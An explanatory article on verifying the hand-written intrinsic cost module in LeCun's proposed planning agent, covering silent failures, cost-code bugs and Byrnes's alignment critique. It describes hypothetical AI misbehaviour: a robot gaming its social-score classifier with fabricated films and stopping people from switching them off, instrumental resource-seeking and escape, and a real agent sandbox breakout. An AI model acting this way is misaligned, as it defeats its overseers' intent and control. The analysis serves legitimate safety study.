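# Verifying a built-in cost module in a learned agent, and how an agent's objective can fail silently

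## What is a built-in cost module, and why might it make an agent safe?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Designers often steer an agent with a cost, a number that they build the agent to keep low. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.) A built-in cost module is a permanent part of the agent that computes the cost with a function the designers write by hand. Learning cannot change this function, so it scores the agent's options in the same way for as long as the agent operates. In many current systems, by contrast, the cost shapes the agent only during training.

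The best-known design of this kind comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) outlines a whole agent but doesn't include a working program. LeCun's aim is a machine "whose behavior is driven by intrinsic objectives" rather than by external rewards (quoted in Wollowski, 2024, teaching slides of the same title).

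LeCun argues that an agent that can act only by minimising its cost cannot get round the safety terms in that cost. Confirming this for a particular agent would require verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what the module should compute. Verification does not show that the specification itself is right. It is also hard because an agent may fail silently, departing from the specified objective without changing any of the measurements the developers are watching. Such an agent passes its tests, and its logs look normal. One way to look for a silent failure is an audit, in which people investigate what objective a trained system pursues.

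### The parts of the agent

In slides for a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes each module's job in one line. Perception uses the sensors to estimate the state of the world as a latent representation, a list of numbers in which a neural network encodes the situation. The world model, which the agent learns from data, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The actor searches for good sequences of actions, and engineers call a module that does this a planner. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

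The cost module returns one number for the agent's "discomfort". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes its two parts. The intrinsic cost module is hard-wired and computes the agent's current discomfort, which can come from damage to the agent or from breaking a hard-coded rule of behaviour. The critic is learned and estimates future intrinsic cost. The agent's overall goal is to keep intrinsic cost low over the long run.

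The paper describes the intrinsic cost only briefly. Byrnes quotes all of its specific statements about the cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, then argues that nobody yet knows how to write a cost that makes such an agent safe. For a robot, LeCun lists terms that a sensor could supply almost directly: excessive force on a limb, dangerous heat or voltage, and a low battery. Other terms help the robot learn, including a drive to stand up and walk and a drive towards new situations, which he calls curiosity. Social terms would make human company and praise rewarding to the robot and human pain unpleasant, and its cost would rise when it wields a dangerous tool. LeCun compares the module to the amygdala, a structure in vertebrate brains, and suggests that the critic's forecasts would play the role of emotions such as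 fear and elation.

Some of these terms take much more work to specify than others. A battery reading is already a number, but the module can score "joy in nearby humans" only if another part of the system recognises joy first.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may alter the intrinsic cost, because a changeable cost would permit behavioural collapse or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The paper gives no further argument, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. An agent can lower its cost by improving what the cost measures or by changing the measurement. If the cost function could learn, any training process that favoured low cost would also favour a function that assigns low cost to everything, and in the limit the agent would have no reason to do anything. Freezing the function prevents this, but the agent may still have other ways to change the measurement,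 because the function depends on the inputs it gets from perception. Tampering is the general name for action by an agent that changes the cost signal or its inputs instead of the state of affairs the cost was meant to measure.

The intrinsic cost is "immutable" only in the sense that its terms are fixed. In the same passages, LeCun allows the configurator to modulate the cost to produce different behaviour at different times, so the influence of the terms varies with the task. A specification that listed the terms but not the rules for modulating them would therefore omit part of what determines the agent's behaviour.

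### One planning cycle

The agent's deliberate way of acting, which LeCun calls Mode-2, runs as a loop. LeCun's slides for a 2022 colloquium at IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, lay it out in a diagram, and in words it goes like this:

1. Perception turns the sensor readings into an estimate of the present state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of n actions, a₀ to aₙ₋₁.
3. The world model predicts the state s₁ that would follow the first action, then takes s₁ as its input to predict s₂, and so on up to sₙ. The robot has not moved yet.
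4. The cost module scores the predicted states.
5. The actor revises the actions to bring the total down, and the prediction and scoring start again. It can do this by gradient descent, which nudges each action in the direction that lowers the cost, or by methods that search through alternative sequences.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors.

The agent then reads its sensors again and repeats the loop. Engineers call this general method model-predictive control. The agent plans some way ahead but carries out only the beginning of the plan before observing again and replanning.

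Step 5 has an exact meaning. Write M for the world model, I for the intrinsic cost, K for the cost of the current task and V for the critic's estimate. The predicted states obey sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ), and the actor looks for the actions that make this total as small as possible:

J = [I(s₁) + K(s₁)] + [I(s₂) + K(s₂)] + … + [I(sₙ) + K(sₙ)] + V(sₙ)

The number n is the planning horizon. The agent cannot simulate its whole future, so V(sₙ) stands for the cost of everything after step n. The colloquium slides attach a single cost C to every predicted state and divide C into an immutable and a trainable part. The version here moves the trainable part, the critic, to the end, where its role is easiest to see, as is common in control engineering. Only I is hand-written and frozen in the sense LeCun intends. V is learned, and the states come from learned perception and a learned world model.

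For example, the designers of a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements might give each route the cost 100h + 0.1d, where h is the predicted probability of hitting a person and d is the distance in metres. The term 100h takes the place of I in the formula. It is a guardrail cost, meant to rule out unsafe actions whatever the task. The term 0.1d is the part of the cost that belongs to the task.

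Suppose the direct route to the door is 40 metres long and passes a bus stop where passengers are getting off. The world model predicts a 5% chance of hitting one of them. The direct route then has a total cost of 9, with 5 for the risk and 4 for the distance. A loop behind the bus shelter is 10 metres longer but empty, and its cost is 5. The robot takes the loop, adding 1 unit of distance cost to avoid 5 units of risk cost. If the robot could plan only 20 metres ahead and the bus stop were beyond that, only V could account for the risk, and its estimate would depend on what the critic had learned about similar streets.

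The two weights make 10 metres of distance equivalent to one percentage point of risk, so the robot will travel farther to reduce risk, but it will also accept more risk to save distance. If the only safe way round were 60 metres longer, the detour would add 6 to the cost and the robot would drive past the bus stop. That choice is appalling, but it is what the specification calls for. When a guardrail is one term in a sum, other terms can outweigh it. Designers who want a prohibition have to write a constraint, for example by discarding every plan with h above one in a million before the robot compares distances.

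### A cost in use and a cost in training

The delivery robot evaluates its cost at every decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and a training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. This usually produces a policy, a learned component that maps a state directly to an action without any search. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun says that in games such as chess the score arrives only when the game is over, and the agent learns by passing credit for it back to the individual moves. He describes a simpler form of the process for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in which people rate the outputs and training shifts the model's parameters towards the outputs they liked.

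Once training ends, a learned policy can run without the cost function that scored it. If somebody deletes the cost function from two finished delivery robots, one that plans and one that runs a trained policy, the planning robot halts or wanders because it has no way to rank one route above another. The other robot carries on exactly as before. Its designers' objective remains only in whatever its parameters retained from training, and finding out what they retained requires studying the robot's behaviour or its network. If the designers instead raise the weight on h from 100 to 1,000, the planner changes its routes at the next decision, although whatever its critic learned still reflects the old weight. The policy doesn't change until somebody retrains it.

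LeCun's 2022 design contains both arrangements. Planning takes time and computation, and an agent that has solved the same problem many times should not need to search again. The agent can therefore compile Mode-2, its planning mode, into Mode-1, its fast, reflex-like way of acting. According to the colloquium slides, the agent first runs the full planning cycle to find the best actions, then trains a policy module to produce those same actions from the state alone. The trained policy can act by itself in Mode-1, or it can give the planner a first guess from which to start the Mode-2 search.

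To know whether a built-in cost governs an agent, one has to know which of these jobs the policy was doing when the agent acted. When the policy supplies a first guess, the cost function still scores the plan before the robot moves. When the policy acts alone, the frozen module has no part in the decision, however carefully its designers protected it, and the robot's safety depends on how well the policy imitates past plans. That imitation can go wrong under distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training or testing and those met later. One form of this error is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the training objective only in training. For example, a delivery policy that kept clear of people in training by staying close to the walls of buildings might still stay close to the walls in a street where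 people queue along them.

### LeCun's case for safety

In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost is largely a set of drives, many of which serve the robot's own upkeep and learning. LeCun's later talks emphasize guardrails. The 2023 MIT slides divide the objective into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and a guardrail objective, made of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture given at Brown University in April, keeps this division and places guardrail costs at each step of the plan and the task cost at the end. When the agent plans on several levels at once, each level has its own guardrails. In LeCun's example of a trip from a New York office to Paris, the upper level sets getting to the airport as a subgoal, and the lower level plans how to get to the street and find a taxi.

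In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun argues that this structure can make an agent safe because engineers can hard-wire the objectives so that the system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks the guardrails. In a July 2025 session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that such a system "can do nothing else" than pursue its objective within those guardrails. He contrasts this with language models, and said in a Paris talk discussed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that AI should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A language model's objective comes from the prompt, which he calls a very weak specification because its effect depends entirely on the model's training.

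Fine-tuning here means further training to correct a finished model's behaviour. In the *Dædalus* conversation, LeCun objects that there is no end to the questions people can ask. Developers train the model on the common ones, but a system that seemed clever answers some of the rest with nonsense. He is talking about wrong answers, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous ones. A planner that scores predicted outcomes can avoid a bad outcome in a situation it has not encountered before, provided that its world model predicts the outcome correctly and its cost function scores it as bad. However, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers.

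The same preference lies behind his advice at Brown to "abandon reinforcement learning" in favour of model-predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not lead to the predicted outcome. Used this way, it never changes the guardrail terms. It can still change which plans have a low total cost, because the world model and the critic both feed into the total that the planner minimises.

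The mathematics on the MIT slides does not support the strongest form of the claim. "Cannot produce" describes a constraint, but the slides describe the agent as finding the action sequence that minimises the objectives. The task term can then outweigh the guardrail terms, as it does when the delivery robot faces a 60-metre detour. Very large guardrail weights or true constraints would fix this, and LeCun's architecture allows either, but "by construction" is true only if someone chooses one and writes it into the specification. Even then, the guarantee covers only predicted states. A planner that discards every plan with a predicted h above one in a million can still hit a pedestrian whom its world model failed to foresee.

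LeCun grants that somebody has to design the guardrails, but his estimate of the difficulty has varied. In the TIME interview he says it is less hard than people make out, because it resembles writing laws for people. In July 2025 he said that it was feasible but "not a solved problem", and that he did not want to minimise its complexity. According to Crest Africa, when Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied by naming submission to humans and empathy as the basic directives, alongside plain rules such as "don't run people over". That plain rule is close to what 100h expresses, but nobody has a comparable formula for empathy.

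LeCun said in 2025 that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next flight is to blow up, and that decades of patient engineering will make the risk that small, as they did for jetliners. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage in which he calls the process "iterative refinement" and accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, without wiping out humanity. TIME's editors added a note to their interview with him that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind aviation safety. Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed him in 2025, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world and AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass tests and get official authorisation before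 it is deployed.

The comparison is a forecast, because the accident rate of jetliners comes from an enormous number of flights, and LeCun himself told TIME that there is not yet a good design for a superintelligent system. Verification also matters more to the comparison than he tends to suggest. Engineers trust a jet engine because they can measure its parts against a specification and test it until it breaks, so the analogy holds for a cost module only if somebody can measure and test it in an equivalent way.

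LeCun's reaction to the accidents of 2026 fits this engineering outlook. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview for *Fortune*, reports that he regards such incidents as "totally preventable". He said that the agents did what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. A sandbox is a barrier around an agent, whereas a guardrail cost affects which actions the agent chooses and would have to work even without a barrier. So the incidents are little evidence for or against built-in costs, but they do show that developers relied on a safety layer that did not do what they believed it did.

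### What researchers have built

Working systems exist for part of this architecture. In the Brown lecture, LeCun presents three that use the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) or a close relative of it. JEPA trains a world model to predict the latent representation of what comes next and to ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet. In DINO-WM, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, a vision network encodes a picture of the present scene and a picture of the desired one. The world model predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and the planner searches for the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the encoded goal. V-JEPA 2, from Assran and colleagues in 2025, was trained on a million hours of unlabelled video and a million images, and a version that takes actions into account plans robot movements. LeWorldModel, from 2026, plans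 on the same principle, but its training method is simpler.

These planners have the formula's K but no I, because their cost is only the distance to a goal in latent space. With this method, the delivery robot would be given a picture of the customer's doorstep and would search for movements that bring its camera's view closer to that picture. Its cost would have no term for pedestrians.

The distance formula is hand-written and fixed, but what it measures depends on the learned encoder. In the extreme case, called collapse in LeCun and Manyika's conversation, the encoder ignores its input and produces a constant output. Predictions are then trivially accurate, and every state is at distance zero from every goal, so the cost module rates every state as a success. Designers know this danger well and build their training methods around preventing it. LeWorldModel, for instance, forces the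 representations to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

LeCun's Brown lecture does not present an agent with the full set of hard-wired drives from the 2022 paper. It places the complete architecture under "long-term vision". Its diagrams with guardrail costs show the proposal, while the one for DINO-WM shows a single cost, labelled "distance". Nobody can yet test the safety claim by running the agent LeCun describes. The available evidence comes from systems that share some of its parts: planners with simpler costs, learned critics and policies, and agents that met their objective only in training.

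## What must hold for the module to work as specified?

Even before anyone builds LeCun's full agent, one can write down what would have to be true for its cost module to govern its behaviour. The module sits in the middle of a chain that runs from the designers' intention to the agent's action. Each link has a condition to meet, and the delivery robot could break any of them:

| Link | Condition | How the delivery robot could break it |
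|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The written cost ranks outcomes as the designers would want | 100h + 0.1d sends the robot past the bus stop when the detour is 60 metres longer |
| Specification to code | The program computes the written cost for every input | A programmer types 10h instead of 100h |
| Situation to inputs | The latent state carries whatever the cost has to read | Perception encodes a person in a wheelchair as a bench |
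| Inputs to forecasts | Predicted outcomes put the plans in the same order as real outcomes would | The world model predicts that passengers will stand still |
| Forecasts to critic | The critic ranks end states by the cost that will really follow | A critic trained on quiet streets gives a school gate a low cost |
| Total cost to action | The robot carries out the plan with the lowest total | The planner never tries the loop behind the shelter, or the policy acts without planning |

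The first row concerns whether the designers chose the right cost, and the other five concern verification. Mistakes in choosing the cost are common. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, a survey of research on training self-driving cars, applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them.

### How one broken link changes the objective

A planner compares plans, so an error matters only if it changes their order. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the cost that a planner computes for an action sequence a as

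c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

Here c_real(a) is the cost the same function would return for the actual outcome, and ε(a) is the error from scoring a predicted outcome instead. The error changes the agent's choice when it favours a worse plan by more than that plan's real disadvantage, but an error common to all plans has no effect.

On the delivery robot's street, the direct route has a true cost of 9 and the loop has a cost of 5. Suppose the world model predicts a 0.5% risk of hitting a passenger on the direct route when the real risk is 5%. The computed cost of that route falls to 4.5, so the robot takes it and drives past the bus stop. The module's code is correct, and the robot has chosen the lowest-cost plan on its list. But if the predicted risks are ten times too low everywhere, the robot behaves exactly as it would if a programmer had typed 10h instead of 100h, and nobody watching it could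 tell which error had occurred.

A true constraint requires more accurate forecasts than a weighted sum does. An error common to all plans is harmless in a weighted sum, but with a fixed limit on h it can push every dangerous plan under the limit.

Jia and colleagues measured a break of this kind in DINO-WM-type planners, whose cost is the distance to a goal picture. They used Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. When they applied the cost function to the picture that the arm's actions really produced, it gave a randomly chosen success a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. When they applied it to the world model's prediction of that picture, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen action would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The researchers then averaged the movements from the 30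 most similar demonstrations, without a world model or cost function. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the demonstrations.

In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, most failures came from the planner's search. On each task the researchers recorded 900 of the candidate plans the planner considered. In 17 of 20 failures the cost function rated a known solution better than all 900, so the search had missed it. Storing the PushT models at lower numerical precision turned these search failures into forecasting failures, although the cost function and the planner were unchanged. These results come from short simulated tasks with a very simple cost, but they show that a sound cost function does not guarantee success by itself.

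The critic can also break the chain. Learned critics can underestimate cost in dangerous regions, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) proposes using a memory of past dangers to raise the estimate. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives a human example of a learned estimate overriding a built-in signal. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug that their innate reward system would score as good, because they have learned to foresee addiction. Some alcoholics and opioid addicts even take medicines that in effect change the innate signal to match their judgement. This is wise for the person, but an engineer who had relied on the innate signal to control the person's behaviour would have lost that control.

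### When a failure is silent

An agent fails silently if, in some situation, it prefers a different option from the one its specified cost favours, but every measurement its developers take is, within ordinary noise, what it would be for an agent that followed the cost. A fault that is silent for one team can therefore be obvious to another that takes one more measurement. A badly chosen cost is not a silent failure, because an agent that minimises it is following its specification.

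Software engineers use the word "silent" in much the same way. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) applies it to bugs that give wrong results without a crash or an error message. Such bugs are hard to detect automatically because no single criterion of correctness covers every function, dataset and context. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. The system found 61 problems, including 32 silent ones in which training continued without an error and the loss, the number that training reduces, kept falling.

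A failure often goes undetected because the tests never include a situation in which the specified cost and the agent's actual preferences disagree. If every trial of the delivery robot is in daylight, more trials will not reveal that its perception misses people at night. Training can also hide a fault in the module by teaching the agent the behaviour the module was meant to produce. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated the working lives of floor layers whose knees wear out at a rate the agent cannot know. A pain signal, combined with a memory of what had hurt, raised the average age at which working life ended from 55.2 to 59.6. For an agent trained beforehand on a whole population of bodies, the same signal added only 0.65 years, because training had already provided most of the protection. A broken pain signal in that trained agent would be easy to miss, and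 would matter most for an individual whose knees wore unusually fast.

Some cost terms have no effect on behavior most of the time. Suppose the term 100h changes the robot's route on one trip in a thousand, independently of other trips. A test of 500 trips then has a 61% chance of containing no such trip, in which case a robot without the term would pass with an identical record. The test would need about 3,000 trips to bring that chance down to 5%.

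An agent can also fail to learn about a cost term that has never fired. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, from July 2026, Byrnes points out that in most agents that combine reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world, a reward term that has never fired does not affect the agent's current goals. A capable enough agent might delete the term before it fired. LeCun's planner has some protection against this because it applies the intrinsic cost directly to each predicted state, so a term can count against a plan the first time it becomes relevant. In the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, a commenter raises the same possibility, asking why anyone with a perfect objective in code would not put it straight into the planner. Beyond the planning horizon, however, LeCun's agent relies on the critic, which has learned nothing about a cost that has never occurred.

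Measurements are most deceptive when they come from the faulty part itself. The delivery robot that underestimates h will log a low predicted risk on every trip, and its developers may take the log as proof of careful driving. An encoder that had collapsed to a constant output would likewise show perfect success. Wen and colleagues guard against this by comparing each part of a training run with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the official release's files or an independent recalculation. They acknowledge that when the training framework runs the same code as the reference, the check cannot detect a bug in that code because the bug affects both. For the robot, an independent reference might be a person's count of near misses in street camera footage.

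### Byrnes's argument

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes follows a social cost term through this chain. LeCun gives no formula for the module's social terms, so Byrnes offers one that he labels as a guess. In his version, developers record video from the robot while it moves about at random. They pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether humans nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. They combine the ratings into one score using a weighted average in which pain counts negatively. They then train a neural network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict that score from any frame, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

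The frozen network has to generalise from the frames people labelled to whatever the robot perceives later. The critic also has to generalise, from the intrinsic costs the robot has encountered so far to the costs of plans it has never tried. Both may face inputs far from their training data.

Ordinary machine learning has this difficulty too, but Byrnes argues that here the agent's own search makes it adversarial. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs receives whatever pictures people happen to take. The Prosociality Score Model sits inside an agent that looks for low-cost actions, so the agent favours inputs that the model wrongly scores as very good. In his example, the robot finds that films of happy people raise its score even though nobody nearby is happy, and it starts making its own. While adjusting settings in the editing software, it finds textures that raise the score much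 further, and it plays the result on a loop. If people might switch the film off, the robot also has a reason to stop them.

The critic is vulnerable to the same kind of search. An agent that can invent technology can choose from an enormous range of plans, and if the critic wrongly gives some bizarre plan a very low cost, a thorough search will tend to find it. The agent would see a brilliant solution in a plan that the engineers would say exploits an error. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to make neural networks robust against inputs chosen in this way, so developers who reproduced the fault could not count on being able to fix it.

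The critic's half of the argument is entirely about verifying whether the critic's estimates track the intrinsic cost, which is taken as given. Whether the other half, about the intrinsic cost itself, also concerns verification depends on what the designers specified. If they specified "joy in nearby humans", the network is an attempt to implement that, and a high score for a film is a failure to meet the specification. If they specified "the output of this frozen network", the film's score is correct by definition. Specifying the network itself therefore makes this part of the module trivial to verify, but the check then provides no information about human joy.

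Byrnes connects his two problems with aspects of what alignment researchers call outer and inner alignment. An agent is outer aligned if its cost tracks what the designers intended, and inner aligned if its view of a plan tracks the cost that the plan will incur. Outer alignment is broader than verification because it also covers the choice of the cost.

### A module that works and a module that is well chosen

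Other parts of Byrnes's argument would apply even if every link after the first worked perfectly. He imagines the robot strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin until they deliriously thank it over and over. A flawless detector of company, joy and praise would give this scene the highest rating. Byrnes offers it as one of countless odd cases that the ratings fail to exclude, not as a prediction of what a robot would do.

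He makes a similar point about hunger, pain and curiosity, which are all in LeCun's list. People might refuse to recharge a robot that tries to keep its battery charged, so the robot has a reason to persuade them or to get access to a charger that nobody else controls. A robot that avoids damage has a reason to limit what people can do to it, and a curious one has a reason to escape from dull work. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency for very different goals to make the same means useful, including resources, survival and freedom from interference. The battery-charging robot would pass the checks in the last five rows of the table, because its sensor is accurate, its forecast is reasonable and its planner finds the lowest-cost plan.

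A laboratory accident shows the same thing on a harmless scale. Byrnes retells in his 2026 post how a student evolved a program to win at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The program learned to ask for moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and its objective rewarded the resulting win by default.

Byrnes argues in a 2023 post that deleting the three drives would not solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and power would be useful even to an agent that wants to design better solar cells. How far an agent would go to gain power depends on its abilities and on the other terms in its cost. Byrnes offers reasoning about this rather than measurements.

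### Replies to the argument

One commenter on the post objected that LeCun's module reads latent representations rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that this might make the classifier's task easier but would make labelling harder, since people would have to rate lists of numbers that encode how the agent represents a scene. He also asked how a fixed module could keep reading representations that change as the agent learns.

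Ivan Vendrov defends the modular design more generally in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, written soon after LeCun's paper appeared. Because the agent plans explicitly, people who can interpret the world model's states could inspect a plan and reject it before the agent acts. Vendrov compares the agent to a self-driving car, whose components engineers can understand and debug one at a time. He adds that the interactions between components need massive and continuing testing, and that most safety-relevant properties will emerge from those interactions.

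The Metaworld results support both parts of his comparison. Jia and colleagues found the fault by separating the components. The cost function passed its own test on real pictures but failed when the world model supplied its inputs. Testing a component alone also leaves out the planner's influence, because in the assembled agent the planner determines which imagined states the cost function and the critic score.

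Vendrov also doubts that the modules will stay separate. If developers train them together, the world model or the configurator could end up containing a policy. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly objected that calling a network "critic" does not make it a good estimate of future cost, and that the actor may learn to pursue something other than what the critic favours. Byrnes replied that he could rename the reward function "function #5829" without changing his argument, because the failures he describes happen when the planner plans and the critic criticises. He also thinks it is useful to know that there are two separate structures, where each sits in memory and what updates it. Both are partly right. An auditor can use the label to identify which network to test and against what standard, and the commenter's two failures are breaches of the table's last two conditions.

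In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov proposes changing the architecture to include an "Altruism Controller", which records how much social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the robot's plans. It may be right for saving energy to dominate when the robot plans how to open a cupboard, but concern for people should dominate its plan for the day. If self-interested terms contribute unusually much to a plan, or the situation is new, the controller makes the robot reason again at a higher level or reconfigures the actor.

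Such a monitor could catch a robot that planned its day around its battery. It would do worse with the happy films, because it uses the same social score that the films inflate, so it would record them as an unusually altruistic plan. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, and he does not claim the design is provably safe. He also suggests training extra parts of the critic to judge whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes objected that he would have no idea what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion of those standards counted.

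### Byrnes's position since 2025

Byrnes has since widened his criticism from LeCun's paper to the whole field. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, he calls LeCun's analysis of the cost module "cursory and flawed", though he credits LeCun with having a proposal when most researchers have none. To show how much depends on a few lines of code, he notes that a program that learns board games becomes superb at losing if developers reverse the sign of its reward. He also argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects. In terms of the chain, a designer may write a penalty for lying and still get a penalty for getting caught because of what the inputs leave out.

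In the July 2026 post, Byrnes extends the warning to any artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) that chooses its actions mainly by reinforcement learning or search. He names LeCun's company, AMI Labs, among those trying to build one, and mostly exempts today's language models, whose behaviour he attributes chiefly to imitation of human text. He now generalises the problem with the Prosociality Score Model to any trained classifier, since maximising a classifier's output leads to inputs far outside its training data, where its scores stop making sense. He thinks a solution probably exists. He considers testing for misalignment worthwhile, but plainly insufficient while nobody knows how to build an agent of this type that deserves to pass.

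Designers could address both generalisation problems by penalising unfamiliar plans, which would keep the agent close to situations where people have labelled the frames and tested the critic. In 2023 Byrnes saw some promise in this idea but feared that it would cripple the agent's ability to learn and invent. By 2026 he expected that developers would be disappointed with an agent that never had a new idea, and would reduce the penalty until the original problem returned. The pressure to reduce it is strongest for agents meant to do original research or run companies. A delivery robot can still do its job under a heavy penalty, because it does not need to invent new routes.

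## Does the code compute the cost that was specified?

Every term in a cost, including a penalty for unfamiliar plans, affects the agent only after a programmer has turned it into code. This step is the easiest to check, because people can read both the specification and the program. The delivery robot's whole cost, 100h + 0.1d, fits on one line. Programmers still get such lines wrong, and a mistake in a cost function is harder to notice than a mistake in most other software.

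### Errors that leave the program running

Suppose the specification gives d in metres, but the map software passes the cost function a distance in centimetres. A 10-metre detour then adds 100 to the cost instead of 1. On the street with the bus stop, the direct route costs 5 for the risk and 400 for the distance, while the loop behind the shelter costs 500. The robot takes the direct route and accepts the 5% risk of hitting a passenger. It would accept a 50% risk too, because a certain collision adds only 100 to the cost, the same as 10 metres of travel.

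In an empty test hall, the faulty robot behaves like a correct one. There is nobody to hit, so h is 0 on every route and both programs rank routes by length alone. Running more trials there would not reveal the fault.

Someone reading the logs might wonder why a 40-metre trip costs 405, but a reversed sign can produce less striking numbers. A robot that minimises −100h + 0.1d takes detours to pass close to people, yet in the empty hall, where h is zero, its costs and routes are both correct.

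Programmers often cap ("clip") large values to keep training numerically stable. Suppose the risk term is the percentage chance of a collision, and the code caps it at 10. A 10% chance and a 90% chance then add the same amount to the cost, so the robot has no reason to prefer the smaller risk. On ordinary trips the risk never reaches 10%, so the cap has no effect.

Normalisation, which rescales numbers to a standard range, is harmless if the code divides the whole cost by a positive constant, because the order of the plans stays the same. But dividing each term by its own recent spread is serious, because it replaces the weights the designers specified. If 100h typically varies by 0.1 in quiet streets and by 5 in busy ones, the code gives the same risk one-fiftieth of the weight in the busy streets, where people are.

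Some errors come from reading the state at the wrong time. Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes, separate attempts that end with success, failure or a time limit. Many simulators reset as soon as an episode ends, so a cost function that reads the state after the last action may receive the first state of the next episode instead. If the robot's simulator ends an episode at a collision, the cost function may therefore miss the collision.

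A cost term may also never activate. If the perception module publishes the risk as "pedestrian_risk" but the cost function looks up "ped_risk" and defaults to 0, the guardrail term is always 0 and no error message appears.

### Why learning hides them

An error in a cost function can go unnoticed because nobody expects a particular number from it, whereas employees who know what they earn will complain if a payroll program computes their wages wrongly. The optimiser lowers whatever cost it receives, so a training curve can fall as smoothly for the wrong cost as for the right one. The critic learns to predict the costs that the code returns, so its forecasts come to agree with the faulty code, and developers may take that agreement as a sign that both are working.

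Bad behaviour doesn't necessarily lead developers to the cost function either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) discusses the usual way of checking a reward, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. If the policy does badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed, and the reward may be wrong even if the policy does well. In the paper's example, the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent's reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

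In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox and colleagues examined eight papers on self-driving cars whose reward functions included hints about how to drive. Only three reported how much reward the trained policies collected. In the other five, readers could not easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward function or from incomplete training.

Developers can also hide an error by unknowingly compensating for it. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight that answered had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A team that found the centimetre robot took too many risks might raise the weight on h from 100 to 10,000, which would exactly offset the wrong unit. The robot would then behave as specified, but the code would contain two errors. If a later programmer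 corrected the unit but not the weight, the robot would travel an extra kilometre to avoid a 1% risk.

### A reversed sign and an incomplete detector

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues describe a reversed sign. They were training a language model to continue a text in a positive tone. A second network, trained on people's ratings, gave each continuation a score r. To keep the output readable, they also penalised the model in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far its word probabilities have moved from those it started with. The total reward was r − βKL, where β is a positive weight.

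While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole total, r − βKL, would give −r + βKL, which rewards the model for departing from natural language and would produce obvious gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The outcome they report is what one would expect if the penalty's two reversals cancelled, since −(r + βKL) = −r − βKL. The model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

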